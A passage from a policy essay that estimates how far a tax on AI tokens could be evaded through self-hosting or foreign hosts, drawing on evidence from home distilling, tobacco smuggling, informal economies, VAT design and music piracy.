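Both rulings would help a government that wanted to tax or regulate AI at home. If enough people ran models themselves instead of buying tokens, the market for hosted inference would shrink, as the market for wheat did when Filburn and other farmers grew their own. But *Raich* is now being challenged too. *Ream cert petition* (2026), filed by John Ream, who wanted to distill at home and lost in the Sixth Circuit, asks the Supreme Court to overrule or clarify it. Husch Blackwell's *Home distilling in the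 United States* (2026) warns that the consequences could extend to any federal rule on small-scale activity at home.

These cases decide what Congress may forbid, not what officials can find. Inspectors could measure Filburn's field from the road. The hobby distillers sued after the federal alcohol tax bureau wrote to one of them about things he had bought, according to Liberty Justice Center's *The Right to Distill Spirits and the Limits of the Taxing Power* (2024). In both cases officials had evidence besides the finished product, but a computer that runs a language model looks much like one that runs games.

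### What keeps home production small

Most people can buy a decent drink cheaply. A home brewer has to clean the equipment, boil the ingredients, wait several weeks and sometimes pour away a bad batch, and saves about 5 cents a can in federal tax. Most people who brew at home enjoy it. The tax would have to be much higher to turn many other drinkers into brewers.

Making alcohol at home becomes worthwhile where legal drink is expensive or hard to get. Razvodovsky (2015), in *Comment on "Some Aspects of Nonbeverage Alcohol Consumption"*, cites a study in which the vast majority of Russians named lower cost and greater availability as important reasons for drinking unrecorded alcohol. Ingredients have to be affordable too. *Alcohol and suicide in the Nenets Autonomous Okrug and Arkhangelsk Oblast, Russia* finds that homemade samogon is uncommon in the Nenets region because sugar costs too much.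 Goods reach this part of Arctic Russia by plane, ship or winter road.

Price seems to affect home distilling more than fear of prison does. The Soviet government could imprison people for owning a still, but home distilling grew anyway. Modern Russia lets people distil for their own use without a licence, as The Moscow Times (2015) reported, yet many Russians continue to buy their vodka.

Some untaxed alcohol is also dangerous. Bootleggers sold poisonous liquor during Prohibition, and methanol, an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill, still turns up in illegal spirits. People who buy from a stranger are most at risk because they can't tell what is in the bottle. Home distillers know their ingredients, though the alcohol vapour in their equipment can catch fire. People who run a language model at home face no comparable physical danger, so they have one less reason to stay with a paid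 provider.

Razvodovsky writes that poorer people and the heaviest drinkers are the most likely to use unrecorded alcohol in Russia. Poorer people save the most relative to their income, and the heaviest drinkers save on the largest quantity. Heavy users of AI likewise gain the most from running their own models, so a token tax could lose a much larger share of tokens than of users.

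## What does tobacco smuggling show about taxes and enforcement?

High tobacco taxes make smuggling profitable, but the amount of smuggling also depends on how well a government controls the supply chain. Nearly all illicit tobacco reaches smokers through hidden sellers. Tobacco smuggling is therefore a better guide to what foreign or unregistered AI hosts might do than to what people do on their own computers.

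### A trade with hidden sellers

WHO's definition of illicit trade, quoted in *Illicit Tobacco in Lithuania*, covers any illegal step in producing, shipping, selling or buying tobacco. In a typical case, a criminal group buys cigarettes from a foreign factory, hides them in a shipping container and supplies shops that sell them under the counter. The *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025), by the official who coordinates Australia's response to illicit tobacco and vapes, explains that the trade uses established smuggling methods and often runs on cash, which is hard to trace.

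Growing tobacco at home is more like running a model at home than smuggling is, but few smokers seem to do it. The plants take months to grow and the leaves need curing, whereas a smuggled pack is ready to smoke. British and Australian law is also less generous to home growers than American law is to home brewers. Britain charges duty on tobacco that people grow for their own use, according to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, and Australia requires a licence to grow any.

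A tobacco smuggler has to let customers know where to buy, so an inspector can pose as a customer. An inspector can do the same with an unregistered AI host, but not with someone who runs a model only for themselves, because that person has no customers.

### How much tobacco is illicit?

The usual estimate is that 11.6% of the world's cigarettes are illicit, which costs governments about $40.5 billion a year. *Trend of Smuggled Cigarette Consumption in Tehran in the Last Two Decades* puts the share at 9.8% in rich countries, 11.8% in middle-income ones and 16.8% in poor ones. These figures come from a 2009 report based mostly on 2007 data, according to *News analysis*.

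Illegal trade on that scale weakens tobacco taxes but does not cancel their effect. The World Bank's *Confronting Illicit Tobacco Trade* (2019) cites an estimate that illegal cigarettes lower the average price by about 4% and raise smoking by about 2%.

Some countries have lost far more of the market to illicit cigarettes. *Tax revenue lost due to illicit cigarettes in South Africa* (Vellios and van Walbeek, 2024) compares the number of cigarettes that smokers reported in national surveys with the number on which companies had paid tax. By this method, the illicit share in South Africa was 5% in 2009, 60% in 2021 and 58% in 2022.

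Tobacco companies pay for many of the other estimates, and high figures help them argue against tax increases. *From smuggling to spin*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, cites a review which found that industry research overstated the illicit market by 17% to well over 100%, depending on the country.

British estimates differ widely. HMRC's figure for 2024–25 is 12%. KPMG, working for Philip Morris International, estimated that 32.3% of the cigarettes smoked in the UK in 2025 were counterfeit or contraband, and that smokers had legally bought another 13% abroad (Asian Trader, 2026). Another tobacco company, JTI, asked smokers to show their packs and put the share without UK duty at 42%, but that figure includes legal purchases abroad.

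HMRC's figure could be too low if smokers under-report how much they smoke, because HMRC estimates total consumption from outside data and subtracts the amount companies have paid tax on. *Tax gaps* (2026) advises readers to rely on the trend more than the level, but revisions can change recent trends too. *Outputs for April 2023 to March 2024* gives an illicit share of 6.9% for 2022–23, which HMRC later revised to 9.1%.

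### Do high taxes or weak controls cause smuggling?

The World Bank reviewed more than 30 countries and found that the illegal share of the tobacco market tends to be larger where taxes and prices are low, according to Tobacco Reporter's *World Bank report*. The Bank regards weak governance, poor regulation and informal distribution networks as far more important causes than price.

That comparison is good evidence that high taxes don't inevitably create a large black market. It is weaker evidence that raising a tax is safe, because rich countries tend to have both high tobacco taxes and effective customs services. A low-tax country with a poorly guarded border could already have a lot of smuggling and still see it grow after a tax increase.

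Both sides of the dispute are describing parts of the same calculation. Smuggling a pack pays when:

*t* > *c* + *p* × *L*

Here *t* is the tax avoided, *c* is the extra cost of hiding the goods, *p* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is what the smuggler then loses in goods and fines. A tax cut lowers *t*, while enforcement raises the other three. Countries that have changed their taxes or enforcement give a better idea of how much each matters.

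### The United Kingdom's long fall

The British government began its strategy against tobacco smuggling in 2000. HMRC's *Outputs for April 2018 to March 2019* reports that the illicit share of cigarettes fell from 22% in 2000–01 to 9% in 2017–18. For hand-rolling tobacco it fell from 61% to 32%. The revenue lost each year fell from £3.4 billion to £1.8 billion, even though taxes rose.

The number of illicit cigarettes fell faster than their share of the market. ASH calculates from HMRC's data that smokers consumed 13 billion fewer of them in 2023–24 than in 2000–01, a drop of almost 90%. Much of the drop occurred because people smoked less overall. If smugglers had held 22% of the smaller 2023–24 market, they would have sold roughly 4 billion cigarettes, but HMRC estimates that they sold 2 billion.

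Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026), by three public health researchers, uses the British record to argue that better enforcement can reduce smuggling without a tax cut. It credits cooperation between agencies, security features on packs and pack tracking. But pack tracking began only in 2019, so it can't explain the earlier fall in smuggling.

The share has since risen again. HMRC's *Outputs for April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) puts it at 10.5% in 2023–24, and it was 12% the next year. ASH points out that the initial rise from 9.1% to 10.5% came from a shrinking legal market, since the number of illicit cigarettes held steady at about 2 billion.

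The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, thinks the illicit market has grown enormously. Tax on cigarettes has risen by 73% since 2020, and legal sales in 2025 were less than half their 2021 level, while surveys show a much smaller fall in the number of smokers. ASH's *Why are UK tobacco sales falling?* (2026) replies that legal cigarette sales have been falling since 2015 and that a temporary jump during the pandemic makes the later decline look steeper. The long fall in smuggling after 2000 is well supported, but it is less clear that enforcement has kept up with the latest tax increases.

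### Canada's tax cut

Canada cut its tobacco taxes in 1994 because smuggling was widespread, and it strengthened enforcement at the same time. The University of Sydney's *Three things Australia must do to end the tobacco wars* (2026) reports that seizures of contraband tobacco fell by 94% within six years, and that a government-commissioned evaluation attributed the fall mainly to the tax cut.

Economics for Health disputes how much the tax cut contributed. It adds that cheaper cigarettes led many young people to start smoking, that 30,000 to 40,000 people may have died as a result, and that illicit trade grew again in the 2000s.

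Seizures are a poor measure of smuggling because they depend on how hard officials look as well as on how much is smuggled. Supporters of Canada's policy cite a fall in seizures as success, while the Australian Border Force's *Record seizures highlight intensified crackdown on illicit tobacco* presents a 496% rise in cigarette seizures as evidence that the agency's work is succeeding.

Much of Canada's contraband tobacco was made in Canada. Manufacturers exported cigarettes to the United States free of Canadian tax, and smugglers brought them back. Economics for Health notes that tobacco companies were implicated in this trade while they campaigned for lower taxes. The government could have tackled the smuggling near its source by making manufacturers account for their exports.

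### Australia's collapse in revenue

Australia has some of the world's highest tobacco taxes, and it has lost control of most of its nicotine market. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) estimates that illicit sources supplied 12% of the nicotine people consumed in 2017 and 80% in 2025. The bureau estimated total consumption from traces of nicotine in wastewater from about 60% of the population, then subtracted legal purchases.

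The 80% includes vapes and other nicotine products. The bureau's figure is 69% on the narrower definition and earlier period used by the ITEC Commissioner, whose own estimate was 50% to 60%. The tax office had estimated only 25% for 2023–24, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis*. Official estimates can therefore be much too low when a market changes quickly, so not every high estimate from the industry should be dismissed.

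Wastewater data also give reason to doubt surveys that show smoking falling. The share of Australians who said in a national survey that they smoked daily fell from 8.3% in 2022–23 to 5.6% in 2025. However, nicotine consumption per person, estimated from wastewater, was 22% higher in 2025 than in 2017. A switch from cigarettes to vapes could explain both results, but smokers may also be less willing to admit to a habit that now often involves an illegal purchase.

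The loss of revenue is easier to measure:

| Financial year | Tobacco excise, in billions of Australian dollars |
|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 16.3 |
| 2022–23 | 12.6 |
| 2024–25 | 7.7 |
| 2025–26 (forecast) | 4.1 |
| 2029–30 (forecast) | Just over 2 |

Shteyman's *Up in smoke* reports that the May 2026 budget forecast A$1.3 billion less tobacco excise revenue for 2025–26 than the government had expected five months earlier. *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*, also by Shteyman, reports that the excise rate rose 112% between 2017 and 2025. After an increase that large, revenue falls if legal sales drop below 47% of their earlier level, and they dropped to less than a third of it.

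The excise on a typical pack was A$30.57 out of a retail price of A$42.99, or about two and a half times the rest of the price, according to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026). A smuggler who brings in a container of 10 million cigarettes avoids about A$15 million in excise and can easily undercut legal shops. If each container costs A$1 million to buy and ship and sells for A$6 million, a smuggler who sends five and loses four still makes A$1 million.

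This helps explain why record seizures haven't stopped the trade. In 2024–25, officials seized about 2.7 billion cigarettes, but the illicit share kept growing. The Border Force says illicit prices are now rising, which would suggest supply is tightening. The statistics bureau's data can't be used to check that claim, because the bureau models illicit prices from import prices and doesn't observe what shops charge.

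Australia's opposition parties proposed in September 2026 to cut the tobacco excise by 80%. Legal sales would have to increase fivefold to raise the same revenue. If 69% of the market is illicit, moving all of those purchases into legal shops would multiply legal sales by only 3.2, and revenue would fall by about a third. People might also smoke more at the lower price, which would recover some of the revenue but harm their health.

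The University of Sydney researchers also support a tax cut, mainly to take customers away from violent criminals. They argue that it needn't close the whole price gap, since each dollar cut makes smuggling less attractive and leaves police a smaller market to deal with. Economics for Health replies that established smuggling networks would adapt, and points out that the UK reduced smuggling while raising taxes. But by its own figures, excise is A$1.55 per cigarette in Australia and the equivalent of 88 cents in Britain, so enforcement has been easier in Britain. The Australian evidence suggests that enforcement gets much harder when most of the price is tax.

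No current proposal for a token tax comes close to Australia's tobacco excise. A 10% tax adds 10 cents to a dollar's worth of tokens, whereas the excise adds about A$2.46 to each dollar of the rest of a pack's price. In November, customers paid on average more than four times what the cheapest host charged for Qwen3.8 27B, so many already pass up a much larger saving than they would get by avoiding a 10% tax. But a foreign host needs no shipping containers or corrupt shopkeepers, so a smaller tax could be enough to make evasion worthwhile.

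Vapes are a better comparison than tobacco for AI safety rules. In Australia, only pharmacies may sell them, in three flavours and with limited nicotine, and the ITEC Commissioner's office estimates that 95.7% of vapes sold there are illegal. The commissioner doesn't think price is the main reason people buy illegal vapes, because they differ so much from the legal ones. Buyers want something legal sellers can't offer. Similarly, a customer who wants a model without identity checks or refusals may go to an unregistered host even if it charges more.

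### Would the same tools work on AI hosts?

Governments that want to control tobacco usually start by licensing makers, importers or shops, and can revoke the licences of those that break the rules. New South Wales and Victoria were the last Australian states to introduce licensing for tobacco retailers. In June 2026, Victoria also introduced a bill to let police and its licensing regulator close shops that sell illegal tobacco (The Straits Times, *Australian state cracks down on illegal tobacco shops as nicotine use surges*, 2026). An Australian minister told Shteyman of very early signs that customers were returning to legal sellers in Queensland, which already had strong closure powers and penalties for landlords.

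A government could license AI hosts in the same way. A host with offices or machines in the country would have reason to comply because the government could close its premises, but this threat would not work on a host with neither. Licensing might still work through gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel, which deal with both foreign and domestic hosts. These gateways resemble importers, and a government could require them to deal only with registered hosts or to collect the tax themselves.

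Another tool is a unique code on every pack. Companies scan the code as the pack moves from factory to warehouse to shop, so an inspector who finds a pack in the wrong place can see where it left the legal supply chain. A pack without a valid code is also suspicious.

Cigarette packs can carry printed codes, but the text a model produces has no pack to print one on. A provider can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text, but an unregistered host could leave it out. An inspector would learn little from a missing watermark, because text that people write has none either. Codes also work because a pack can be in only one place, whereas anyone can copy text.

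Governments also place legal obligations on manufacturers and shippers. WHO's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a treaty in force since 2018, requires its members to make tobacco companies check their customers and watch for orders larger than the intended market could plausibly need. Companies can do this because sellers have to keep ordering cigarettes. A host needs to get an open-weight model's file only once and can then sell any amount of output.

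The host does need a steady supply of computing power. If it rents machines, the cloud company could check who it is and see how much computing it uses, much as a shipper can notice unusual cargo. A host that owns its machines avoids that scrutiny, and controls on AI chip sales would affect it only when it bought more chips.

Penalties work only if officials can find the offender or something the offender owns. In 2024–25, HMRC reported 118 criminal convictions over tobacco and 1,730 civil penalties, worth £19.1 million, for evading customs and excise duties. Tomlinson (2025), a British minister, said in *Tobacco* that illicit tobacco was costing £1.8 billion a year in revenue. The civil penalties equalled about 1% of that. The tax due on the cigarettes that British officials seized would have been £636.6 million, so losing goods probably hurts smugglers more than penalties do.

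Unlike a tobacco smuggler, an AI host has no stock to lose. If a government blocks one request, the host can answer the next at almost no extra cost. Officials could seize servers inside the country, but they would need another government's help to act against a host abroad.

Officials have a better chance of enforcing the rules through payments. A corner shop can take cash for smuggled cigarettes, but a foreign host can't easily take cash from its customers. If they pay by card, the government can order banks and card companies to refuse payments to hosts that don't register. Customers can get around this by using cryptocurrency, though it is less convenient. A free service has no payments to block, which matters little for a percentage tax, since no tax would be due, but a great deal for a safety rule.

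A government can also tell internet providers to block a host's address, which resembles a border check. But customers can get around the block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country, and the host can move to a new address. A block would probably stop casual customers and large companies that want to obey the law, but would do much less to stop people looking for an unregistered host.

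## What do informal economies show about firms that supply themselves?

A company that avoids a tax on bought services by doing the work itself is still much easier to tax than a household or an unregistered trader, because it keeps accounts and many other people know what it buys. But those accounts record its spending better than the services it produces for itself.

Officials can learn about wages and sales between registered companies from records that other people keep. They learn much less about a street trader who takes cash, and nothing about a family that cooks its own dinner. In developing countries, income tax reaches only a fraction of earners, so governments rely mainly on consumption taxes, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Informality, Consumption Taxes, and Redistribution*.

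### How large is the informal economy?

Emran and Stiglitz (2005), in *On selective indirect tax reform in developing countries*, define the informal sector as the part of the economy that escapes taxes on goods and services. This usually includes both farming and village trades that national statistics count and the "shadow economy" that people hide from officials. They cite estimates that the shadow economy equalled 39% of GDP in developing countries and 12% in the mostly rich OECD countries between 1989 and 1993. In Nigeria and Egypt it was between 68% and 76%. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, cites a similar 2010 estimate for developing countries, about 40% on average and up to 70%.

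All of these figures are old and less precise than they look. Nobody can count hidden trade directly, so economists infer it from things like cash and electricity use. Suppose a country has $120 billion of cash in circulation, and its recorded trade seems to account for only $100 billion of it. The extra $20 billion pays for $100 billion of hidden trade if it changes hands five times a year, and $160 billion if it changes hands eight times. People might also be keeping the extra cash at home as savings.

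Some estimates also use tax rates to predict how much activity people hide. Researchers can't use those estimates as evidence that higher taxes cause more hiding, because the method assumes it.

Under Emran and Stiglitz's definition, a company that runs its own AI model would be part of the informal sector, at least for a token tax, even though it hides nothing. Estimates of informal economies don't measure this kind of activity, so the 12% figure for rich countries is not a forecast of how many firms would self-host.

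### When a tax makes in-house work pay

Suppose 100 companies each pay a contractor $100,000 a year to clean their offices. Using their own staff instead would cost from $100,000 to $150,000 a year, spread evenly across the companies. With no tax, they all use the contractor.

A 10% tax raises the contractor's price from $100,000 to $110,000. The 20 companies that can do the work for less than that now do it themselves, at an average cost of $105,000. Together they spend an extra $100,000 on the same clean offices, and the government collects none of this tax from them.

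| Tax on the contractor's price | Companies that switch | Resources wasted | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| 20% | 40 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| 30% | 60 | $900,000 | $1.2 million |
| 40% | 80 | $1.6 million | $800,000 |

Doubling the rate from 10% to 20% quadruples the waste but raises revenue by only 50%. Revenue peaks at a rate of 25%. If in-house costs varied more across companies, fewer companies would switch at each rate, and revenue would peak at a higher rate.

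Value-added tax (VAT) mostly avoids this problem, because a registered business gets back the VAT it pays on its purchases. The exceptions are businesses such as banks, which in many countries charge no VAT on most of their services and can't reclaim what they pay. If VAT is 20%, a bank pays $120,000 for a cleaning contractor that charges $100,000 before tax, so it will hire its own cleaners if they cost $110,000. A hotel with the same costs reclaims the $20,000 and keeps the contractor. A token tax on business use, with no refund, would give every company the same incentive as the bank to supply itself.

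### Can a broader tax do more harm than good?

Piggott and Whalley (2001), in *VAT Base Broadening, Self Supply, and The Informal Sector*, argue that self-supply made a Canadian tax reform harmful. At the start of the 1990s, the government replaced a high tax on manufactured goods with the Goods and Services Tax, which had a lower rate and also covered most services. Economists usually favour such a change because a low tax on many things distorts what people buy less than a high tax on a few. But many people can avoid a tax on house painting by doing the work themselves or paying a neighbour in cash, whereas hardly anyone can avoid a tax on refrigerators by making one at home.

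In Piggott and Whalley's model of the Canadian economy, the reform left the country as a whole worse off because this shift to untaxed work outweighed the benefits. Poorer households gained because they do much of the informal work that richer households pay for, and the new tax made their registered competitors more expensive. The overall loss was much larger when the model included income tax, which already gives people a reason to prefer untaxed work.

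This is a simulation, so the result depends on how easily people in the model can switch between taxed and informal products. Emran and Stiglitz point out that the model treats the two as perfect substitutes, but a homeowner who wants an insured electrician might not accept an informal one. Keen (2007), in *VAT Attacks!*, accepts the argument but sees it as a general point about broad consumption taxes, one that would count equally against a retail sales tax.

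Emran and Stiglitz apply similar reasoning to poor countries, which the IMF and the World Bank had encouraged to cut taxes on trade and raise VAT instead. Their model sets the world price of every good at 1. If *τ* is the tariff on a good and *v* is the VAT, consumers pay:

price from a registered producer = 1 + *τ* + *v*

price from an informal producer = 1 + *τ*

An informal producer pays no VAT, but a tariff lets it charge more by raising the price of competing imports. With a tariff of 10% and VAT of 15%, the formal price is 1.25 and the informal price is 1.10. If the government abolishes the tariff and raises VAT to 25%, the formal price stays at 1.25 but the informal price falls to 1.00, which gives buyers more reason to buy informally. Emran and Stiglitz show that this kind of reform can leave a country worse off under conditions they consider plausible. They knew of no empirical work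 that had tested this.

The main objection is that informal producers still pay VAT on things they buy. An unregistered tailor charges no VAT on a suit but pays it on imported cloth and can't reclaim it. In *VAT, Tariffs, and Withholding*, Keen (2007) reports that developing countries commonly collect more than half of their gross VAT at the border. Emran and Stiglitz model a VAT that applies only to registered producers' sales, and Keen doubts that anyone would recommend a VAT that left out imports. Emran and Stiglitz had anticipated this objection and replied that VAT collected at the border is really a trade tax if officials can't tax the competing goods made at home.

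The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both see some value in taxing what informal producers buy when nobody can tax what they sell. According to Haibara (2017), the harm in Emran and Stiglitz's model also depends on buyers switching readily between registered and informal goods. Haibara finds that a reform designed to leave consumption unchanged would make people better off.

Keen's point applies to AI at home. In the earlier cost example, the $3,000 machine runs 10% of the time. With 20% VAT on the computer and electricity, a household that buys it just to run a model already pays $1.68 of VAT per million tokens, more than the 42 cents paid by someone who buys the same tokens from a host at $2.08. A gamer who already owns the computer pays only 9 cents, on the electricity.

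Most companies would reclaim the VAT on their servers, but a type of tax Keen describes could reach them. Many developing countries charge importers a withholding tax, which registered firms subtract from their income tax bill. Pakistan's was 6% in 2007. Unregistered traders have no bill to subtract it from, so they bear the full cost. A government could likewise tax AI servers and let paid hosts subtract the charge from the token tax they owe, so that only those who self-host would bear it.

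### Do records make people pay?

A tax evader gets caught if the tax office carries out an audit and the audit uncovers what the evader hid. Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, writes this as:

*p* = *a* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance of getting caught, *a* is the chance of an audit, and *d* is the chance that an audit finds the evasion. Good records raise *d*. Records that an employer or a bank sends to the tax office can also raise *a*, because officials can see whose tax return doesn't match them.

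Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties had reported and substantial on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties report most Danish income.

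The Danish audits probably understate the difference, because even a thorough auditor will miss some cash that left no trace. People earn such cash mostly in work that no third party reports.

Pomeranz tested whether records also keep companies honest about their taxes. Chile charges 19% VAT, and a company that buys something for $1,000 before tax can subtract $190 from its own VAT bill if it has a receipt. The buyer therefore wants a receipt for the full amount, while the seller would prefer to write one for less or not write one. Consumers can't subtract the VAT, so they have little reason to ask for a receipt.

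In 2008 and 2009, the Chilean tax authority sent letters that hinted at an audit to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms. The letters raised the median VAT payment by about 12% compared with that of firms that got no letter, and the effect wore off after about 15 months. Letters that appealed to taxpayers' sense of duty had no clear effect on the median payment.

Among the 133,156 firms that sold to both businesses and consumers, the letter raised the chance that a firm reported higher consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other businesses, the rise was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero, probably because firms were already reporting most of these sales, since the buyers had receipts. Some firms may have taken the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular, though Pomeranz found no sign of that in interviews beforehand.

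A second experiment in Chile covered 5,600 small firms that officials suspected of evasion. The tax authority told a random half that an audit was coming. Those firms' suppliers then paid more VAT, but the firms' customers did not. This fits the explanation, since an audit of a buyer's receipts can expose a seller who hid the sale. Because of an earthquake and administrative delays, officials audited only 27% of the firms, but the disruption seems to have affected both halves about equally.

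Most Chilean firms kept these records in handwritten books that officials saw only during an audit. Records can therefore discourage evasion even when they aren't automatically sent to the tax office, but Pomeranz stresses that they work only if firms believe they might be audited.

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to give consumers a reason to want receipts, as businesses already have. From 2007, shoppers who asked for a receipt got part of the tax back and a chance to win a monthly lottery. They could check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it hadn't. Naritomi compared retailers with wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms, and found that the scheme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years.

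The government kept much less than that suggests, because retailers also reported higher expenses and the state paid rewards on many sales that shops would have reported anyway. Naritomi estimates that tax revenue, net of rewards, rose by 9.3%. That is still a good return, but evidence from similar schemes elsewhere is mixed.

Rewards like these might persuade customers to report an unregistered AI host. They would not work for home use, which has no seller to report. People would have to report themselves, and would do so only if the reward were larger than the tax.

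### What an inspector could find at a self-hosting company

When a company buys a $350,000 AI server, both the supplier and the company record the transaction. The company wants a record because it can deduct the cost from its taxable profit. Its outside auditors and staff also know about the server.

A household can't deduct the cost of a computer, so it has little reason to keep the receipt, and nobody audits its equipment.

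The company's records are weaker evidence of how much it uses the model. In Chile, the buyer and the seller wanted different figures on the receipt, so each checked the other. A company that generates its own tokens is both buyer and seller, and if it owes tax on them, it has a reason to report a low figure. It may count tokens to plan capacity or divide costs between departments, but no outsider has a separate record to check that count against.

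It would therefore be easier to tax what a company spends on running its own models than to tax each token. The server with eight B300 processors described earlier costs roughly $203,000 a year, so a 10% tax would be about $20,000. An inspector could check most of the spending from invoices. The company could still claim that it uses the server for other work half the time, which would be hard to disprove.

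Small firms fall between large companies and households. In Chile, they reacted more strongly to the audit letters, which suggests they had been evading more. Pomeranz's estimates suggest that up to two-thirds of the difference arose because small firms sell more to consumers, who don't ask for receipts. A three-person design studio has proper invoices for its one powerful computer, but it probably uses it for images and video as well as language models.

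### Making the buyer declare the tax

Governments already ask buyers to pay some taxes that a seller didn't collect. Most American states have a sales tax, and someone who buys from an out-of-state seller that doesn't charge it owes the same amount as a "use tax". Businesses declare it on their regular tax returns, and state auditors can check their purchase invoices. Consumers are supposed to declare it too, but few do. States got much more of the tax owed on online purchases after 2018, when the Supreme Court let them require out-of-state sellers to collect it.

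Countries with VAT use a "reverse charge" for many services that businesses buy from abroad. If a European company buys $10,000 of tokens from a foreign host and VAT is 20%, it declares $2,000 of VAT itself. Most companies reclaim that $2,000 on the same return and pay nothing, but a bank that can't reclaim it has to pay. When consumers buy digital services from abroad, the European Union instead requires the foreign seller to charge the VAT.

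A token tax could work the same way for companies that buy from a foreign host. At a 10% rate, an American company that bought $10,000 of tokens would owe $1,000. If it left the purchase out of its books to avoid the tax, it would lose an income tax deduction worth $2,100 at the 21% federal rate. A profitable company would therefore lose money by hiding the purchase, though it might try to record the tokens as some other kind of software. Consumers don't have this reason to report the purchase, because they can't deduct it.

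Use taxes and reverse charges normally apply to purchases, and a company that runs its own model doesn't buy inference. To tax that company, a government has to treat it as if it had sold itself the service. European VAT law already lets member states do this when a business produces a service for its own use and couldn't have reclaimed all the VAT on buying it. Such a tax removes a bank's tax reason for employing its own cleaners instead of hiring a contractor. The charge on deployers in H.R. 10044 would also tax companies without a sale.

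Extending such a tax to households would cost more than it raised, even if everyone were honest. A 10% tax would bring in $2.60 a year from the gamer in the earlier example who runs a model 1% of the time, and $26 from someone who uses the machine ten times as much. Emran and Stiglitz cite a 1990s estimate that even a well-run VAT cost OECD governments about $100 a year for each registered business, and the business another $500. Households could file a simpler form, which would cost less, but someone would still have to check it.

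## What share of AI use could move out of reach?

With a tax of around 10%, perhaps 3% of the tokens people now buy would move to self-hosting within a few years. This estimate depends on assumptions nobody can check yet, and other plausible assumptions give figures from 0.1% to 19%. The government would probably lose a smaller share of the tax revenue, because the tokens that move most easily are the cheapest.

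### Where the comparison with drink and tobacco fails

Unlike cigarettes or home-distilled spirits, a model costs almost nothing to copy, and no government could slow its spread by rationing an ingredient. The Next Web's *Alibaba’s new small model runs on a laptop* reports more than 3 million downloads of Qwen3.8 27B in its first three days by one count, and over a million by another, though many of those won't represent new users.

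The equipment is different too. A still is only good for distilling, whereas a computer that runs a language model can also be used for games and video editing. Many people already own one and can try a model without buying anything.

Both differences make it easier to switch to a local model than to home distilling. But switching to a local model is less attractive, because a model that runs at home is usually weaker than the best one on sale, which keeps improving, while samogon contains the same alcohol as shop-bought vodka.

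### Did free copying empty the market for music?

Songs also cost almost nothing to copy, and by the late 1990s many people owned a computer that could play them. Napster, a program for sharing music files, appeared in 1999. US revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion that year to about $7 billion in 2014, according to the Recording Industry Association of America.

Copying doesn't explain all of that fall. Shops such as iTunes also let people buy one song for 99 cents instead of a whole album for $15. Economists disagreed about how much copying hurt sales. *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) compared downloads and sales of the same albums in 2002 and found that downloads had almost no effect on sales. Most later studies found some harm. Rob and Waldfogel (2006) asked American students which albums they had bought and downloaded for *Piracy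 on the High C's*, and estimated that each downloaded album reduced purchases by about 0.2 albums.

On that estimate, the industry lost one sale for every five albums students downloaded, and the students would never have bought the other four. People who run a model at home may likewise use it for things they wouldn't have paid a provider to do. If so, a government that counted every token produced at home as a lost sale would overestimate its losses.

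US music revenue later recovered to $17.7 billion in 2024, with 84% of it from streaming, though after inflation that is still more than a third below the 1999 figure. Copying a song was no harder than before, but for about $10 a month, services such as Spotify let people play almost any song on their phones immediately, without searching for files. *As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage, Does It Stimulate or Depress Music Sales?* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) found that Spotify reduced both piracy and paid downloads.

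Hosted AI is already as convenient as music streaming, and people who leave it usually accept a weaker product, while a copied song sounds much the same as a bought one. Both points suggest that AI companies would lose fewer customers than record companies did. But copying music was illegal, and record companies sued thousands of people for it, whereas downloading an open-weight model is normally legal. The record industry's experience shows that a paid market can shrink by half when free copies are available and still survive.

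### How to estimate the share

A simple estimate multiplies three shares:

share that moves = task share × hardware share × switching share

The task share is the fraction of AI use that a model running at home can handle. The hardware share is the fraction of that use that comes from people with a suitable machine. The switching share is the fraction of the use meeting both conditions that people would move to a local model.

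The three shares are correlated, so multiplying figures from separate surveys can give a very wrong answer. Suppose local models can handle 50% of AI use, 20% of people own a suitable machine and 10% of people would switch. Multiplying gives 1%. But the people willing to switch may also be the ones with suitable machines. If all of them are, the answer is 50% of 10%, or 5%. Correlation can also lower the result. Programmers, for example, tend to own powerful computers but often give AI harder work, which local models are less likely to handle.

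### How much of the work can a local model do?

The best evidence on simple questions comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who gave about a million of them to more than 20 open-weight models in 2025. Roughly half were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems in subjects like mathematics and physics. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, handled 71.3% of the questions, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. A model with 8 billion weights handled 57.5%.

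The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it counts a question as handled if any of the models got it right. To get that result, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), a smaller test of turning text into diagrams of cause and effect, has the same problem. The largest local models passed 77% of the tasks, and could match the best cloud model's 91% only if someone chose the right local model for each task after seeing the results.

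The 71.3% figure could overstate or understate what people would be willing to move. It could be too high because, for the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, itself an open-weight model, so a local answer could pass and still be worse than a leading closed model's. The figure could also be too low, because people lose nothing by moving a question that the closed model would also get wrong. On the reasoning problems, the best local model got 64.9% right, while at least one of three leading closed models got 82.9% right.

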